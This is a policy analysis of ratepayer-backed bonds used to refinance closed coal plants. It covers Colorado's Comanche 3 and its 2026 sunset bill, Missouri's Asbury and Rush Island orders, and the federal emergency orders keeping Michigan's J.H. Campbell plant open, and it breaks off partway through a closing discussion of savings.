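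Xcel argued that repairing Comanche 3 and running it until its planned closure was the cheapest way to keep the power supply reliable in the near term. The repair costs support this. The work would cost $15 million to $26 million, or about $20 to $35 per kilowatt of capacity, while utilities paid an average of $492 per kilowatt for one type of pollution control in the 2010s. Xcel expected to pay only about $4.6 million after insurance. A company with no interest in protecting its return might well have made the same choice, although these figures leave out fuel, upkeep and the risk of another breakdown.

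The larger question is how customers should repay what they still owe when the unit closes. As of April 2026, the commission still had to approve any major recovery of the unit's costs. A bond like the ten-year one in the earlier example would save customers about $10.7 million in present value for each $100 million they owe.

That comparison assumes customers would otherwise repay the full balance. They have reason to question this, because they have been paying for Comanche 3 even though it often didn't work. If the commission found that mismanagement had caused some of the cost and disallowed about 11 percent of the balance, customers would save as much under ordinary rates as they would by refinancing the full balance with bonds.

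The commission could disallow some of the costs and let Xcel refinance the rest, which would save customers more than either step alone. But it would need to settle any dispute over mismanagement before issuing an irrevocable financing order. Colorado's law allows for this by requiring the commission to find the costs reasonable.

### The attempt to make the bonds compulsory

Utilities have been reluctant to use the bonds. In October 2025, COPRRR, a state office that reviews Colorado's regulators, recommended letting the Public Utilities Commission direct investor-owned electric utilities to use them when that would lower customers' costs (*2025 Sunset Review Public Utilities Commission*, 2025). Legislators put the recommendation into a bill they needed to pass anyway, because the law establishing the commission was due to expire in September 2026.

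As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1326* (2026) would have let the commission order a utility to apply for a financing order, which could have required the utility to recover its costs through bonds. In those cases, the bill would have removed the protection for utilities that preferred ordinary rates, so a utility that refused to issue the bonds would have risked not recovering its costs at all.

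The bill would also have let the bonds cover any pre-tax cost the commission approved, not just closed plants and disaster prevention. The commission's director, Rebecca White, told legislators in April that the bonds could protect customers from the cost of "very large types of investments that will be needed in the future," according to KUNC's *Bill reauthorizing utilities commission passes, stripped of some contentious provisions* (2026).

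Clare Valentine of Western Resource Advocates, the environmental group that had defended the San Juan bonds, told a House committee that the commission should be able to order utilities to use the bonds when customers would benefit. She said utilities have reason to avoid the bonds because bond financing can reduce their profits. She added that the bonds were useful in some cases but not "a magical tool."

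Sarah Montalbano of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Denver, opposed the measure. Her *Testimony on the Sunset Review of the Public Utilities Commission* (2026) focused on natural gas equipment that might lose its value as state policy moves customers away from gas. She argued that the state would be creating these losses and then using the bonds, which were meant to protect customers, to carry out its policy.

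The bonds would repay utilities for whatever costs the commission approved, although Montalbano described them as forcing utilities to "write down" these losses. She is more persuasive in her broader concern that legislators may look less closely at whether a policy is worth it if they can spread its cost over 30 years of electricity bills. The bill's summary mentions only electric utilities, so it is unclear how much gas equipment the bill would have covered.

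Montalbano (2026) reports in *Colorado's PUC Sunset Bill Lost Its Worst Provisions* that utilities warned compulsory bonds would damage their credit and raise the cost of borrowing for necessary upgrades. This is hard to accept for a single closed plant, because the utility gets its money back at once and can use it to pay off debt. It is more plausible for the bill as introduced, because if the commission could move any large investment into bonds, shareholders would have trouble predicting which investments they would be allowed to earn a return on. A bill limited to plants already approved for closure would have avoided much of this problem.

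Compulsory bonds could also discourage closures. A plant usually closes early only if the utility proposes it, and a utility would be less willing to do so if the commission could then take away its return on the balance. The power to order bonds would be safest for a plant like Comanche 3, where the utility has already committed to a closing date. For other plants, the commission would have to weigh the savings on one closure against the risk that utilities would propose fewer.

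Colorado Politics warned in a headline that regulators could make customers pay for Comanche 3 "for decades." The bonds would only refinance what customers already owed. But a 30-year bond sold in 2030 would leave them paying for the plant until 2060, which is a good argument for a shorter bond, like Karn's.

The House committee approved the bill nine to four, along party lines, on April 23. Xcel, business groups and labor groups opposed the bond provision, and the House passed the bill without it on May 11. The Colorado General Assembly's *Sunset Public Utilities Commission* (2026) page shows that the governor signed the final version on May 29 and that it took effect on August 12. The new law keeps the commission in place until 2033 but gives it no power to order the bonds, so Xcel can still decide whether to seek them for Comanche 3.

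The issue could return before the unit closes. The new law requires the commission to begin studying changes to energy planning by December 1, 2026, and to report to legislators a year later. Under the version the House passed, the study would consider changing how utilities recover costs so that their incentives better match state policy.

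## Missouri: bonds for plants that were closing anyway

Liberty, the trade name of the Empire District Electric Company, retired its Asbury coal plant in March 2020, almost 18 months before Missouri first allowed ratepayer-backed bonds. The bonds Liberty sold in 2024 therefore can't have caused the closure. Ameren Missouri's Rush Island coal plant closed later, after a federal court found that the company had broken clean-air law.

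Missouri's law, which took effect on August 28, 2021, lets electric utilities refinance the cost of retiring a power plant or of an extreme event such as a severe storm. It covers plants that had already closed. Plant costs include the undepreciated balance, cleanup and "accrued carrying charges," minus certain tax benefits and the value of scrap. The Missouri Public Service Commission must find that closing the plant early was reasonable and prudent, that recovering the cost through bonds is just, reasonable and in the public interest, and that customers can expect a net present value saving. The "just and reasonable" test lets the commission cut a cost even when the utility did nothing wrong, which New Mexico's commission cannot do.

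### Asbury's short second life

Asbury opened in 1970 with a capacity of about 200 megawatts. Its owner had invested about $113 million in the plant by 2008, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals in *In the Matter of the Petition of the Empire District Electric Company* (2023). The owner then added $33 million of equipment to remove nitrogen oxides and, in 2014, a $141 million system to control other pollutants. Liberty said these upgrades would keep the plant running through 2035. The upgrades accounted for 73 percent of the plant's undepreciated balance when it closed.

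The order approving the bonds, the Missouri Public Service Commission's *In the Matter of the Petition of The Empire District Electric Company* (2022), describes how the plant came to run less. Liberty used to run Asbury even when other plants were cheaper, because its coal transport contract required minimum deliveries. In 2016 it renegotiated the contract and let the regional power market determine when the plant ran. Asbury produced 76 percent of its maximum output in 2010 and 47 percent in 2019.

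In its 2016 long-term plan, Liberty favored running Asbury until 2035. By 2019 its analysis showed that closing the plant would save customers an expected $93 million over 20 years, and would be cheaper than keeping it open in scenarios with a combined probability of 94 percent. Closing also avoided $20 million of work on coal ash. The plant used up its coal and stopped generating on December 12, 2019.

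The Office of the Public Counsel, which represents utility customers, was the only party to call the closure imprudent. It accused Liberty of making Asbury uncompetitive to justify building wind farms that would enlarge its rate base. Utilities have that incentive, but the commission found no evidence that Liberty had acted on it. Public Counsel also pointed to Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when power prices rose sharply and Asbury could have earned a great deal if it had still been open. The commission called this hindsight, because Liberty had enough capacity to meet the regional market's reliability rules when it decided to close the plant.

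### How $159 million became $83 million

Liberty asked for $140.8 million of bonds for Asbury, and the commission allowed $82.9 million. The main items were these:

| | Liberty's figure | Commission's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on the plant, including two abandoned projects | $159.4 million | $159.4 million |
| Dismantling and cleanup | $30.5 million | $30.5 million, less scrap value |
| Credit for what customers paid after closure | −$43.5 million | −$78.7 million |
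| Credit for deferred taxes | −$17.0 million | −$29.4 million |
| Total, including other items | $140.8 million | $82.9 million |

The commission did not cut the plant's balance. The bond was much smaller mainly because customers had kept paying for Asbury in their ordinary rates for 29 months after it stopped running. Under a settlement of an earlier rate case, Liberty had tracked those payments from January 2020 so that the commission could credit them to customers later. PNM's customers also paid for a closed plant, but they got most of their money back only after a court fight and a settlement.

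The parties disagreed about which payments to credit. Liberty had collected depreciation on the closed plant, which reduced what customers owed. It had also collected its full 6.77 percent cost of capital, and argued that shareholders were entitled to that return because closing the plant was prudent. The commission gave the return back to customers. On a balance of this size, the return is roughly $25 million before tax, which probably accounts for most of the $35 million difference between the two credits.

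Liberty also asked for a 6.77 percent return on the unpaid balance until it sold the bonds, while Public Counsel wanted it to get no return. The commission allowed a return only from June 2022, when Asbury was removed from ordinary rates, and set it at 4.65 percent, Liberty's cost of long-term debt. It reasoned that a plant that no longer serves customers should not earn a profit for shareholders. The Missouri Public Service Commission's *Order Nunc Pro Tunc* (2023) corrected the original order's final instructions, which had mistakenly used a higher blended rate. On $82.9 million, the 4.65 percent rate saves customers about $1.8 million a year compared with Liberty's request.

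Liberty and the commission's staff disagreed about the arithmetic of the deferred-tax credit as well as the principle. As at Karn, customers had paid some taxes in advance, and Missouri's law requires a credit for the present value of that benefit. The staff spread the $22.3 million balance over 13 years and discounted each year's share at 4 percent, which came to $17.1 million. Liberty calculated $4.7 million. The commission found that Liberty had discounted the money twice, first year by year and then again as a sum. Both sides agreed on a separate tax credit of $12.3 million.

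### Should shareholders have paid for the upgrades?

Public Counsel wanted the commission to disallow the remaining cost of the 2014 pollution controls. It argued that the equipment was no longer useful and that Liberty's managers had chosen to close the plant. It didn't claim that installing the controls had been a mistake.

The commission refused because it had already found the closure prudent. It also accepted a Liberty witness's argument that shareholders shouldn't automatically bear the loss when an investment turns out worse than expected, because regulators pass the gain to customers at the next rate case when one turns out better. This is a good reason not to make shareholders bear the whole loss, but a less convincing reason to protect them completely, because their ordinary return already pays them for taking some risk.

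Liberty might have done worse without the bonds. In Liberty's 2021 rate case, the commission's staff recommended dividing Asbury's unrecovered cost between shareholders and customers. Liberty then withdrew the plant from that case and applied for bonds under the new law. Nobody knows whether the commission would have followed its staff, but the bond case removed the possibility that it would divide the cost that way.

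In its *Initial Post-Hearing Brief*, Liberty accused its opponents of relying on "rough justice." It said the law specified which costs a utility could recover, and that if the commission cut prudent costs anyway, other utilities would avoid the bonds and invest less in replacing old plants.

Liberty appealed and lost on every point in August 2023. The court held that a prudent closure does not entitle a utility to recover every related cost, and that the commission may leave some market risk with shareholders. The law refers to carrying charges but sets no method for calculating them, so the commission could choose the rate.

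### Adding the storm

The commission combined the costs of Asbury and Winter Storm Uri in one bond sale. It expected this to save more than $1 million in fees and attract more investors. Liberty had spent about $193 million on extra fuel and power for its Missouri customers during the storm, and the commission allowed $199.6 million, including interest and other costs.

The commission withheld 5 percent of the fuel and power costs, or nearly $10 million, although it found no imprudence. Liberty's ordinary rates make shareholders absorb 5 percent of any fuel cost above the expected level, to give the company a reason to buy carefully. The commission didn't want the bonds to pay Liberty more than ordinary rates would have.

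That rule is sensible, but it is harder to apply to Asbury. Under ordinary rates, customers pay 95 percent of a fuel overrun, by a fixed formula. Nobody could say how much they would have paid for a closed coal plant under those rates, and the estimated saving from the bonds depends on that amount.

### What the bonds cost and saved

Liberty sold $305.5 million of triple-A bonds in January 2024, according to its *Issuance Advice Letter* (2024), which reported the final terms to the commission. Of these, $180.5 million pay 4.943 percent and $125 million pay 5.091 percent, with the last payment scheduled for January 2037. The average rate is 5.03 percent, and customers will pay about $114 million in interest. The expected rate had been 2.47 percent in January 2022 and 4.28 percent by the hearing that June.

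The letter says the Asbury part of the bonds will save customers $14.6 million in present value. Liberty had forecast $32 million in its petition, according to the appeals court, and $48 million in testimony, according to the commission. The projected savings shrank as interest rates rose and the commission cut the amount.

Even $14.6 million looks too high. The saving in the letter is $15.1 million before discounting, so discounting 13 years of payments reduced it by only 3 percent. In the same letter, discounting reduces the total cost of the bonds by 27 percent, from $452.8 million to $330.0 million. If the Asbury saving arrives at the same pace as the bond payments, it is worth about $11 million.

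The parties had argued over the discount rate before the sale. Liberty and the staff used 6.77 percent for Asbury, while Public Counsel wanted to use the bonds' own interest rate, which it said would show little benefit. The commission chose 6.77 percent for Asbury and 4.65 percent for the storm costs. The second rate was Liberty's cost of long-term debt, which an investment banker testifying for the staff had proposed using.

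The saving probably depends more on the return customers would have paid without the bonds than on the discount rate. Both the bonds and the ordinary repayment plan would have lasted 13 years, so the discount rate changes the saving only slightly. But the commission had decided that 4.65 percent was a fair return on Asbury while Liberty waited to sell the bonds. If it had allowed the same return for the next 13 years under the ordinary plan, bonds at 5.03 percent plus fees would have saved customers nothing. The bonds save money only if the commission would otherwise have allowed a much higher return on a closed plant.

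Upfront costs came to $8.9 million, or 2.9 percent of the bonds, compared with about 1.6 percent for Karn. About $2.6 million went to advisers and lawyers working for the commission and its staff, who could help plan the sale but not direct it. The commission had expected running costs of about $444,000 a year, but the final figure was $2.6 million, including $2.1 million for income tax.

That tax may cancel much of what customers won in the deferred-tax dispute. The commission told the appeals court that Liberty could collect the tax owed on the bond charge from customers. At $2.1 million a year for 13 years, the tax is worth about $20 million today. The letter doesn't divide it between Asbury and the storm, so its effect on the Asbury saving is uncertain.

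Customers began paying about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in March 2024, roughly 0.3 cents of it for Asbury. Liberty had proposed dividing the cost by each customer group's share of its revenue, with households paying 45 percent. The commission instead charged everyone the same amount per kilowatt-hour, apart from an adjustment for power lost on the lines. Closing Asbury lowers the cost of energy, and customers benefit in proportion to how much they use.

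### Rush Island and the owner's own breach

Rush Island, a plant of nearly 1,200 megawatts south of St. Louis, is a harder case than Asbury because its owner, Ameren, had broken the law. In 2017 a federal judge found that Ameren had violated the Clean Air Act by making major upgrades there in 2007 and 2010 without the required permits. He later ordered the company to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide, and an appeals court upheld that order in August 2021. That December Ameren said it would close the plant instead, and it did so in October 2024.

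In June 2024 the commission authorized about $470 million of the roughly $519 million in bonds Ameren had requested for the closure. The company sold about $476 million of bonds that December at about 4.85 percent. Customers will pay about $205 million in interest if they repay the bonds in level payments over 15 years.

The commission had to find the closure prudent to authorize the bonds. That finding covers only whether retiring the plant was reasonable, and retirement may well have been the best choice left in 2021 even if Ameren should never have been in that position. Under Missouri's prudence standard, as the commission set it out in the Asbury case, regulators judge each decision separately, based on what managers knew at the time. The decision to upgrade without permits therefore needs its own review.

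There is a reasonable argument for charging customers most of the balance, because they used the plant's power for decades and obeying the law would also have cost them money. If Ameren had applied for permits before the upgrades, it might have had to install scrubbers then, and customers would have paid for the scrubbers plus a full return on that investment. Or it might have skipped the upgrades and closed the plant sooner, leaving a different balance.

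But customers shouldn't pay more because the company broke the law. A utility that can pass on the full cost of a violation has less reason to avoid one, and customers had no say in whether Ameren sought a permit. Shareholders should bear the difference between what customers pay now and what they would have paid if Ameren had complied. That could include legal costs and any extra cost of replacing the plant in a hurry. The difference is probably less than the whole balance, though calculating it requires a guess about how Ameren would have complied.

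The Asbury case suggests that the commission has the power to make such a cut. The commission withheld a return and 5 percent of the storm costs from Liberty, which it had found prudent, and the appeals court upheld both decisions. The commission could presumably also reduce recovery for a company that a federal court had found in violation of the law. As with Comanche 3, it would have to make any cut to the bonds before the financing order. After that, it could compensate customers only through ordinary rates.

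### Paying for a past closure or causing a new one

Asbury's bonds financed a closure that Liberty had already decided on, so their benefit to customers was cheaper financing. The $93 million that Liberty expected customers to save from the closure should not count as a benefit of the bonds. If bonds lead an owner to close a plant it would otherwise have kept running, their benefits also include the savings on fuel and upkeep and the reduction in pollution. It might be worth paying that owner more than it would receive through ordinary rates.

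Rush Island falls between the two. The bond law took effect less than four months before Ameren announced the closure, when the company could still choose to install scrubbers instead. Scrubbers would have added to its rate base, so the prospect of recovering the old balance in full may have made closing the plant more attractive. But the court order had already ruled out running the plant as before, and Ameren had committed to closing it by the time it applied for the bonds in late 2023.

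Liberty's warning about other utilities is still somewhat persuasive, because owners deciding whether to close a plant will look at how the commission treated Asbury. Liberty's shareholders got back the balance on the plant but lost their return from the month after it stopped running. The next utility therefore has a reason to keep its plant open until it has a financing order. Missouri's law lets a utility apply for that order before closing a plant and lets the commission attach conditions, so the commission could require a firm closing date in exchange for the bonds.

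## J.H. Campbell: federal orders to keep a closing plant open

A state commission can hold a utility to a closing date, but the federal government can order the plant to stay open anyway. Consumers Energy planned to shut its J.H. Campbell coal plant in West Olive, Michigan, on May 31, 2025. Eight days before that, the US Department of Energy ordered the company to keep it available for another 90 days. The department has since issued six more orders, and the latest runs through February 12, 2027.

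Campbell has no ratepayer-backed bonds. If it did, customers would have to keep repaying them even though the plant never closed.

### The plan to close Campbell

Consumers Energy spent several years preparing to replace Campbell with a mix of new and expanded power sources. The Michigan Public Service Commission and MISO, which runs the power grid across 15 states, approved the plan. They found that the replacements would meet reliability standards, cost less, pollute less and more than make up for the lost power, according to *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the first order. Canary Media reports that the closure was part of a strategy to save customers $600 million through 2040. The plant would have closed about 15 years before the end of its design life.

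Consumers Energy had used bonds for Karn 1 and 2 but chose a regulatory asset for Campbell. Under the settlement the Michigan commission approved in June 2022, customers repay the plant's undepreciated balance through ordinary rates, and shareholders earn a 9 percent return on the part they financed.

That return is a little lower than a utility usually earns, but it costs customers much more than bonds would. In the earlier example of a utility financed half by lenders and half by shareholders, cutting the shareholders' return from 10 to 9 percent lowers customers' yearly cost from about 8.8 to about 8.2 percent of the balance. A bond would lower it to about 5 percent. The regulatory asset has one advantage over bonds: the commission can revise it if the plant stays open.

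### How the emergency orders work

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order a power plant to run during a war or an emergency. The law's examples of an emergency include a sudden rise in demand and a shortage of electricity, generating equipment or fuel. The secretary can act without notice or a hearing.

An order that conflicts with environmental law can last only 90 days, but the department can renew it as many times as it considers necessary. A company that obeys is protected from liability, even if a court later overturns the order. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 orders between 1977 and 2024, all for short crises such as hurricanes and extreme heat, and 61 in the past two years.

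The Department of Energy issued its first Campbell order on May 23, 2025, citing possible power shortages in the Midwest that summer. It renewed the order each time one was about to expire. Michigan's Attorney General, Dana Nessel, was still asking the department to reconsider its fifth order, from May 2026, when the department was a few months from issuing a seventh.

The latest order directs MISO and Consumers to use "economic dispatch," meaning the plant should run when its power is cheap enough to compete. This limits losses on fuel, but Consumers still has to pay for staff and upkeep to keep the plant ready for when the grid needs it.

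### What it costs, and who pays

Through June 2026, Campbell's net cost under the orders was $259 million, after $239 million in revenue from MISO, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*. The revenue covered a little less than half of the total cost. UA.News' *US Department of Energy issues seventh order preventing Michigan coal plant closure* reports that Consumers expects to seek $303 million for the period through September. That is about $620,000 a day since the planned closing date, in line with the "over $600,000" a day that the Sierra Club attributes to the company.

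Consumers' lawyer gave the appeals court a far lower figure at a May 2026 hearing, saying the orders had cost a net $43 million so far, according to Canary Media. The period covered by the $259 million figure ended only about six weeks later, too soon to explain the gap, so the two figures probably measure different things. The larger one is the better guide to what customers may owe because it comes from the company's filing on its costs.

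The federal government ordered the plant to run, but electricity customers are likely to pay for it. Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'* reports that Consumers Energy wants to recover the money from customers in Michigan and ten other states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale power sales, has to decide how much the company recovers and how to divide the cost. *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority*, a November 2026 analysis of the ruling by the law firm Benesch, described cost recovery for plants under these orders as unresolved.

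Customers across the region share the cost because the department claims the whole region faces an emergency. Some therefore pay for a plant their own regulators never reviewed. Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, estimated that the orders for aging coal plants could cost his state's customers $117 million over the next few years, according to The Daily Beast's *Court Deals Trump Humiliating Blow Over ‘Energy Emergency’*.

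These are only the costs of keeping the plant running. Michigan customers also owe the plant's undepreciated balance, which they would have owed even if Campbell had closed on time.

### The court ruling and the seventh order

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations challenged the first order. On September 11, 2026, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously ruled that the department had exceeded its authority. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that section 202(c) applies when inadequate supply creates a risk of substantial harm that requires immediate action by the department rather than the states.

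Her reasoning rests partly on the role of states, which have regulated power plants for almost a century and decide which ones to build or close. Two other parts of section 202 let states and utilities coordinate their planning or ask for federal help. If the department could order a plant to run whenever it disagreed with a state's plan, those provisions would serve little purpose.

The evidence for an emergency was also weak. The department relied on a national reliability assessment, but that assessment found that MISO had adequate resources for normal peak demand that summer. The department later argued that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years. The court answered that ordinary planning exists to handle such risks. It did not rule out an order ahead of a foreseeable crisis if the danger requires immediate action and the state won't act in time.

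The ruling struck down only the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier, so it didn't close Campbell. In October the department asked the full court to rehear the case, and a coalition of states led by West Virginia supported the request (Lotshaw 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The department issued its seventh order on November 13. By November 18, Michigan and the environmental groups had opposed a rehearing (Mehta 2026, *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing*). As of late November 2026, Campbell was still open and the request was pending.

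The later orders stand until the department withdraws them or a court sets them aside, although CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* describes the new one as defying the court. Unless the full court overturns the ruling, the later orders look legally weak, because the department says the conditions behind its original order persist, and the judges have already found that those conditions were not an emergency.

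The department's best new argument comes from the severe cold of early 2026. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that keeping plants like Campbell available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives." Environmental groups say there is no evidence that Campbell has ever prevented an outage. An extra 1,420 megawatts must help in a cold spell, but to prove that it prevented blackouts, the department would need to show that the region would have run short without it, even with the replacements Consumers had arranged.

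Ted Kelly of the Environmental Defense Fund told Grist that the plant emitted 2,000 tons of sulfur dioxide and 1,000 tons of nitrogen oxides from the first order through June 2026. The court also warned that, over time, a plant that runs by federal order can lower the price other plants earn for being available, which discourages companies from building the new capacity the department says the region needs.

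### The other plants

The department has used these orders to keep seven plants open past their retirement dates, six that burn coal and one that burns oil and gas. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) names five of the coal plants:

- J.H. Campbell in Michigan
- R.M. Schahfer in Indiana
- F.B. Culley in Indiana
- Craig in Colorado
- Centralia in Washington state

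CBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping west Michigan coal plant open* also lists a coal plant in Florida and the oil and gas plant, which is in Pennsylvania. According to a Sierra Club tracker, the total cost to customers is more than $600 million, over half of it from Campbell. Challenges to several other orders were on hold until the court decided the Campbell case, so the ruling could affect them too.

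Emergency orders account for only part of the slowdown in coal closures. The Department of Energy says more than 17 gigawatts of coal capacity scheduled to go offline remained available in 2025, according to FOX 17's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant to remain available*. Even if all six coal plants under orders were as large as Campbell, they would make up only about half of that capacity. Most of the rest presumably stayed open because their owners changed their plans. A state can guard against such changes by making a closing date a condition of the bonds, but that wouldn't bind the department.

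### What an order would do to a bond deal

If a utility had sold bonds to refinance a plant's undepreciated balance and the department then ordered the plant to stay open, the bond charge would continue, because the financing order is irrevocable whether or not the plant is running.

The Sierra Club's hypothetical coal plant shows what customers would lose. The last column below assumes that the utility has already bought wind power to replace the plant, that it sells the coal power for the same $20 that the wind costs, and that its own customers bear the whole loss.

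| Cost per MWh | Before closure | Bonds, plant closes | Bonds, plant stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the coal plant | $34 | – | $34 |
| Wind power | – | $20 | $20 |
| Repaying the balance | $21 | $10 | $10 |
| Revenue from the coal power | – | – | −$20 |
| Total | $55 | $30 | $44 |

Customers would keep the $11 saving from cheaper financing but lose the $14 saving from replacing coal with wind. They would still be better off than without the bonds, because they owed the balance anyway. If the wider region shared the loss, as Consumers has proposed for Campbell, the utility's own customers would lose less.

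The comparison gets worse if the bonds also cover closing costs, severance and job training, as San Juan's did. If a federal order then kept the plant open, customers could be repaying money borrowed to tear it down and to compensate workers who still had their jobs. They might also have to pay for new parts, since any money the utility spends to keep a plant running after it has left the rate base is a new cost to recover, on top of the bonds.

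If the state had approved the bonds to get the plant closed, the public would lose more than customers would from an emergency order to keep it open. A commission might agree to repay a utility in full, and give up its power to disallow part of the balance, because the utility promised to stop burning coal. After the order, the utility would keep the money even though the plant was still polluting.

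No federal order appears to have kept open a plant whose early closing was financed with ratepayer-backed bonds. Karn, San Juan, Asbury and Rush Island had all closed before the first Campbell order. Of the plants now under orders, Campbell has a regulatory asset instead of bonds, and no Colorado utility appears to have issued coal bonds that could cover Craig. Centralia's owner sells power on the market and has no captive customers to repay a bond. Culley's owner, CenterPoint, has coal bonds outstanding, but they paid for a different Indiana plant, A.B. Brown. News reports on the orders for Schahfer and the Florida plant mention no bonds, though this is weaker evidence that none exist. The risk is greater for plants that have yet to close, such as Comanche 3.

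### Ways to reduce the risk

Making the charge depend on the closure would defeat the purpose of the bonds, because investors would demand a higher rate or refuse to buy them if a federal order could suspend the charge.

A commission could instead make the utility responsible, as New Mexico's did when PNM agreed to refund part of its bond interest from its own money. But a utility under a federal order must run the plant, and section 202(c) protects it when it complies, so a penalty for missing the closing date would probably fail in court. A requirement that the utility pass on any profit from the plant's power would be easier to defend, though there has been no profit to share at Campbell.

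The utility could also wait to sell the bonds until the plant has shut for good. The orders so far have kept plants from retiring, and the department would find it much harder to revive one that has lost its workers and equipment. But in the earlier example, where bonds at 5 percent replace a 7.4 percent cost of capital, each year of delay costs customers about $2.4 million for every $100 million they owe. The delay, and its cost, could continue indefinitely if the department kept renewing its order.

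When to sell the bonds depends on why the state wants them. If customers will owe the full balance whatever happens, an early sale is better for them, because the bonds lower financing costs whether or not the plant closes. If the state is giving up something to get the plant closed, it should wait until the plant has closed, and leave dismantling and severance costs out of any bonds sold earlier.

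## What the record shows about savings and closures

Ratepayer-backed bonds have reduced what customers pay for closed coal plants, though by much less than utilities forecast. There is little evidence that the bonds caused the closures. The table compares four plants in Michigan, New Mexico and Missouri.

| | Karn 1 and 2 | San Juan | Asbury | Rush Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount authorized | $688 million | $360 million | $83 million | about $470 million |
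| Amount issued | $646 million | $343 million | part of a $305.5 million sale | about $476 million |
| Forecast interest rate | 1.8% | – | 2.5% | – |
| Actual average rate | about 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.0% | about 4.9% |
| Utility's forecast saving | $126 million | $6.87 a month per household, including cheaper power | $32 million to $48 million | – |
| Saving after the sale | about $30 million | – | $11 million to $15 million | – |
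| Time from order to bonds | 3 years | 3 years 7 months | about 1½ years | 6 months |
| What led to the closure | Settlement of the company's long-term plan | Expiring ownership agreement and coal contract | Cheaper power elsewhere | Court ruling that the owner broke clean-air law |

Karn's customers saved about a quarter of the forecast amount, and Asbury's customers saved less than half, partly because interest rates rose before the bonds were sold. The commission also reduced the amount of the Asbury bonds, which lowered the saving from refinancing but left customers owing less.

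The saving was about 5 percent of the amount borrowed for Karn and 13 to 18 percent for Asbury. Asbury's bonds last about twice as long, and a longer bond nearly always looks better when a commission discounts payments at the utility's cost of capital, so the higher percentage doesn't make Asbury the better deal.

Ameren sold the Rush Island bonds six months after its financing order, so a long wait isn't inevitable. Selling quickly saves customers money if interest rates then rise and costs them money if rates fall, and nobody can reliably predict which will happen. But a commission can at least ask for the estimated savings at several interest rates before it issues an irrevocable order.

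### The coal bonds are a small part of the market

Saber Partners counted 108 sales of ratepayer-backed bonds by US utilities between 1997 and June 2025, worth $87.4 billion in total. Nearly half of the money went to stranded costs from opening electricity markets to competition. Storm repairs took 27 percent and wildfires 14 percent. Coal closures accounted for seven deals worth $2.2 billion, or 2.5 percent of the total.

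The coal total is probably too low. Consumers Energy's two coal bond sales, DTE's two and PNM's one add up to $2.2 billion alone, though DTE's also covered some tree trimming. Saber may have put other coal deals under a different heading, such as regulatory assets. Adding Rush Island, Asbury's share of Liberty's bonds and a bond sale in Louisiana would bring the total to about $3.1 billion.

Three other states have had coal deals:

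- In Indiana, CenterPoint refinanced its A.B. Brown plant in 2023 with bonds that pay just over 5 percent.
- In Louisiana, Cleco sold $305 million of bonds in March 2025.
- In Kentucky, Kentucky Power sold bonds in June 2025 that held a 13 percent rate increase to 6 percent, according to Louisville Public Media's *Kentucky Power says state lawmakers could help hold electricity rates down*.

Even $3.1 billion is only about 3 percent of the "over $100 billion" that Brattle estimated utilities had yet to recover on their coal plants in 2021. The comparison is rough because customers have since paid down some of that balance, but most customers are repaying coal plants through ordinary rates.

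State legislatures have shown more interest in the bonds than utilities have. By 2023, at least ten states allowed them for early coal closures and another 13 for stranded assets generally, according to Daily Energy Insider's *NARUC considers securitization for managing early coal plant retirements*. Utilities appear not to have used some of these laws, including Colorado's, for coal.

### Did the bonds bring closures forward?

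In theory, the bonds could lead coal plants to close earlier. An owner that fears losing its undepreciated balance has a reason to keep an uneconomic plant open, and the bonds remove that fear by paying the owner at once.

The dates suggest that access to these bonds did not prompt most of the closures. DTE announced its three closures in 2016, six years before its first coal bonds. PNM gave notice that it would leave San Juan almost nine months before New Mexico passed its bond law. Liberty shut Asbury before Missouri had such a law. Ameren announced Rush Island's closure after Missouri's law took effect, but a court had already ordered it to install scrubbers if it wanted to keep the plant.

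Karn is the best candidate for a closure that bonds brought about. Michigan's bond law had existed since 2000, and Consumers Energy agreed to close the units in the same settlement that committed it to apply for bonds. But three years later the company agreed to close Campbell about 15 years early without bonds, in return for a regulatory asset paying shareholders 9 percent. The company evidently wanted assurance that it would get its money back, and a regulatory asset was enough. Xcel also plans to close Comanche 3 around 2030, though it has not secured any bonds.

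Four Corners is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a commission refuses the bonds. PNM wanted to leave the plant at the end of 2024, the commission refused the bonds, and PNM still owns its share. But this doesn't show that bonds speed up an exit, because the commission also refused the transfer, so PNM couldn't have left on those terms however it recovered its costs. Approval would have brought forward PNM's exit but not a closure, since the plant would have gone on burning coal under its new owner.

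A better test would compare closures in states that passed bond laws with closures in similar states that didn't, before and after the laws took effect. Gowrisankaran and colleagues instead compared regulated states with competitive ones. Their model helps explain why a regulated utility might keep coal plants open, but bonds can both encourage and discourage closure, because they protect the utility's balance but end its return. Which effect is stronger depends on what the commission would otherwise have allowed.

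Such a comparison would also be difficult. New Mexico passed its bond law together with a carbon-free electricity target and a limit on emissions from coal plants, so a researcher would struggle to tell which of the three led a plant to close. States may also pass bond laws because a utility has already decided to close a plant. The bonds have paid for little more than a dozen plants, too few for a statistical study to detect a modest effect.

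The bonds may still have made some closures easier to agree on. The owner gets its balance back and customers get a lower bill, so they have less to dispute. That could speed up a settlement even where the owner would eventually have closed the plant anyway. But these cases don't prove that it did, and a legislature that mainly wants plants to close shouldn't count on a bond law to close them.

### Cheaper financing and cheaper power

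Causation matters for the savings too. The bonds deserve credit for cheaper financing in any case, but for cheaper power only if they brought the closure forward. For a single plant:

benefit of the bonds = financing saving + (yearly saving from closing × years brought forward)

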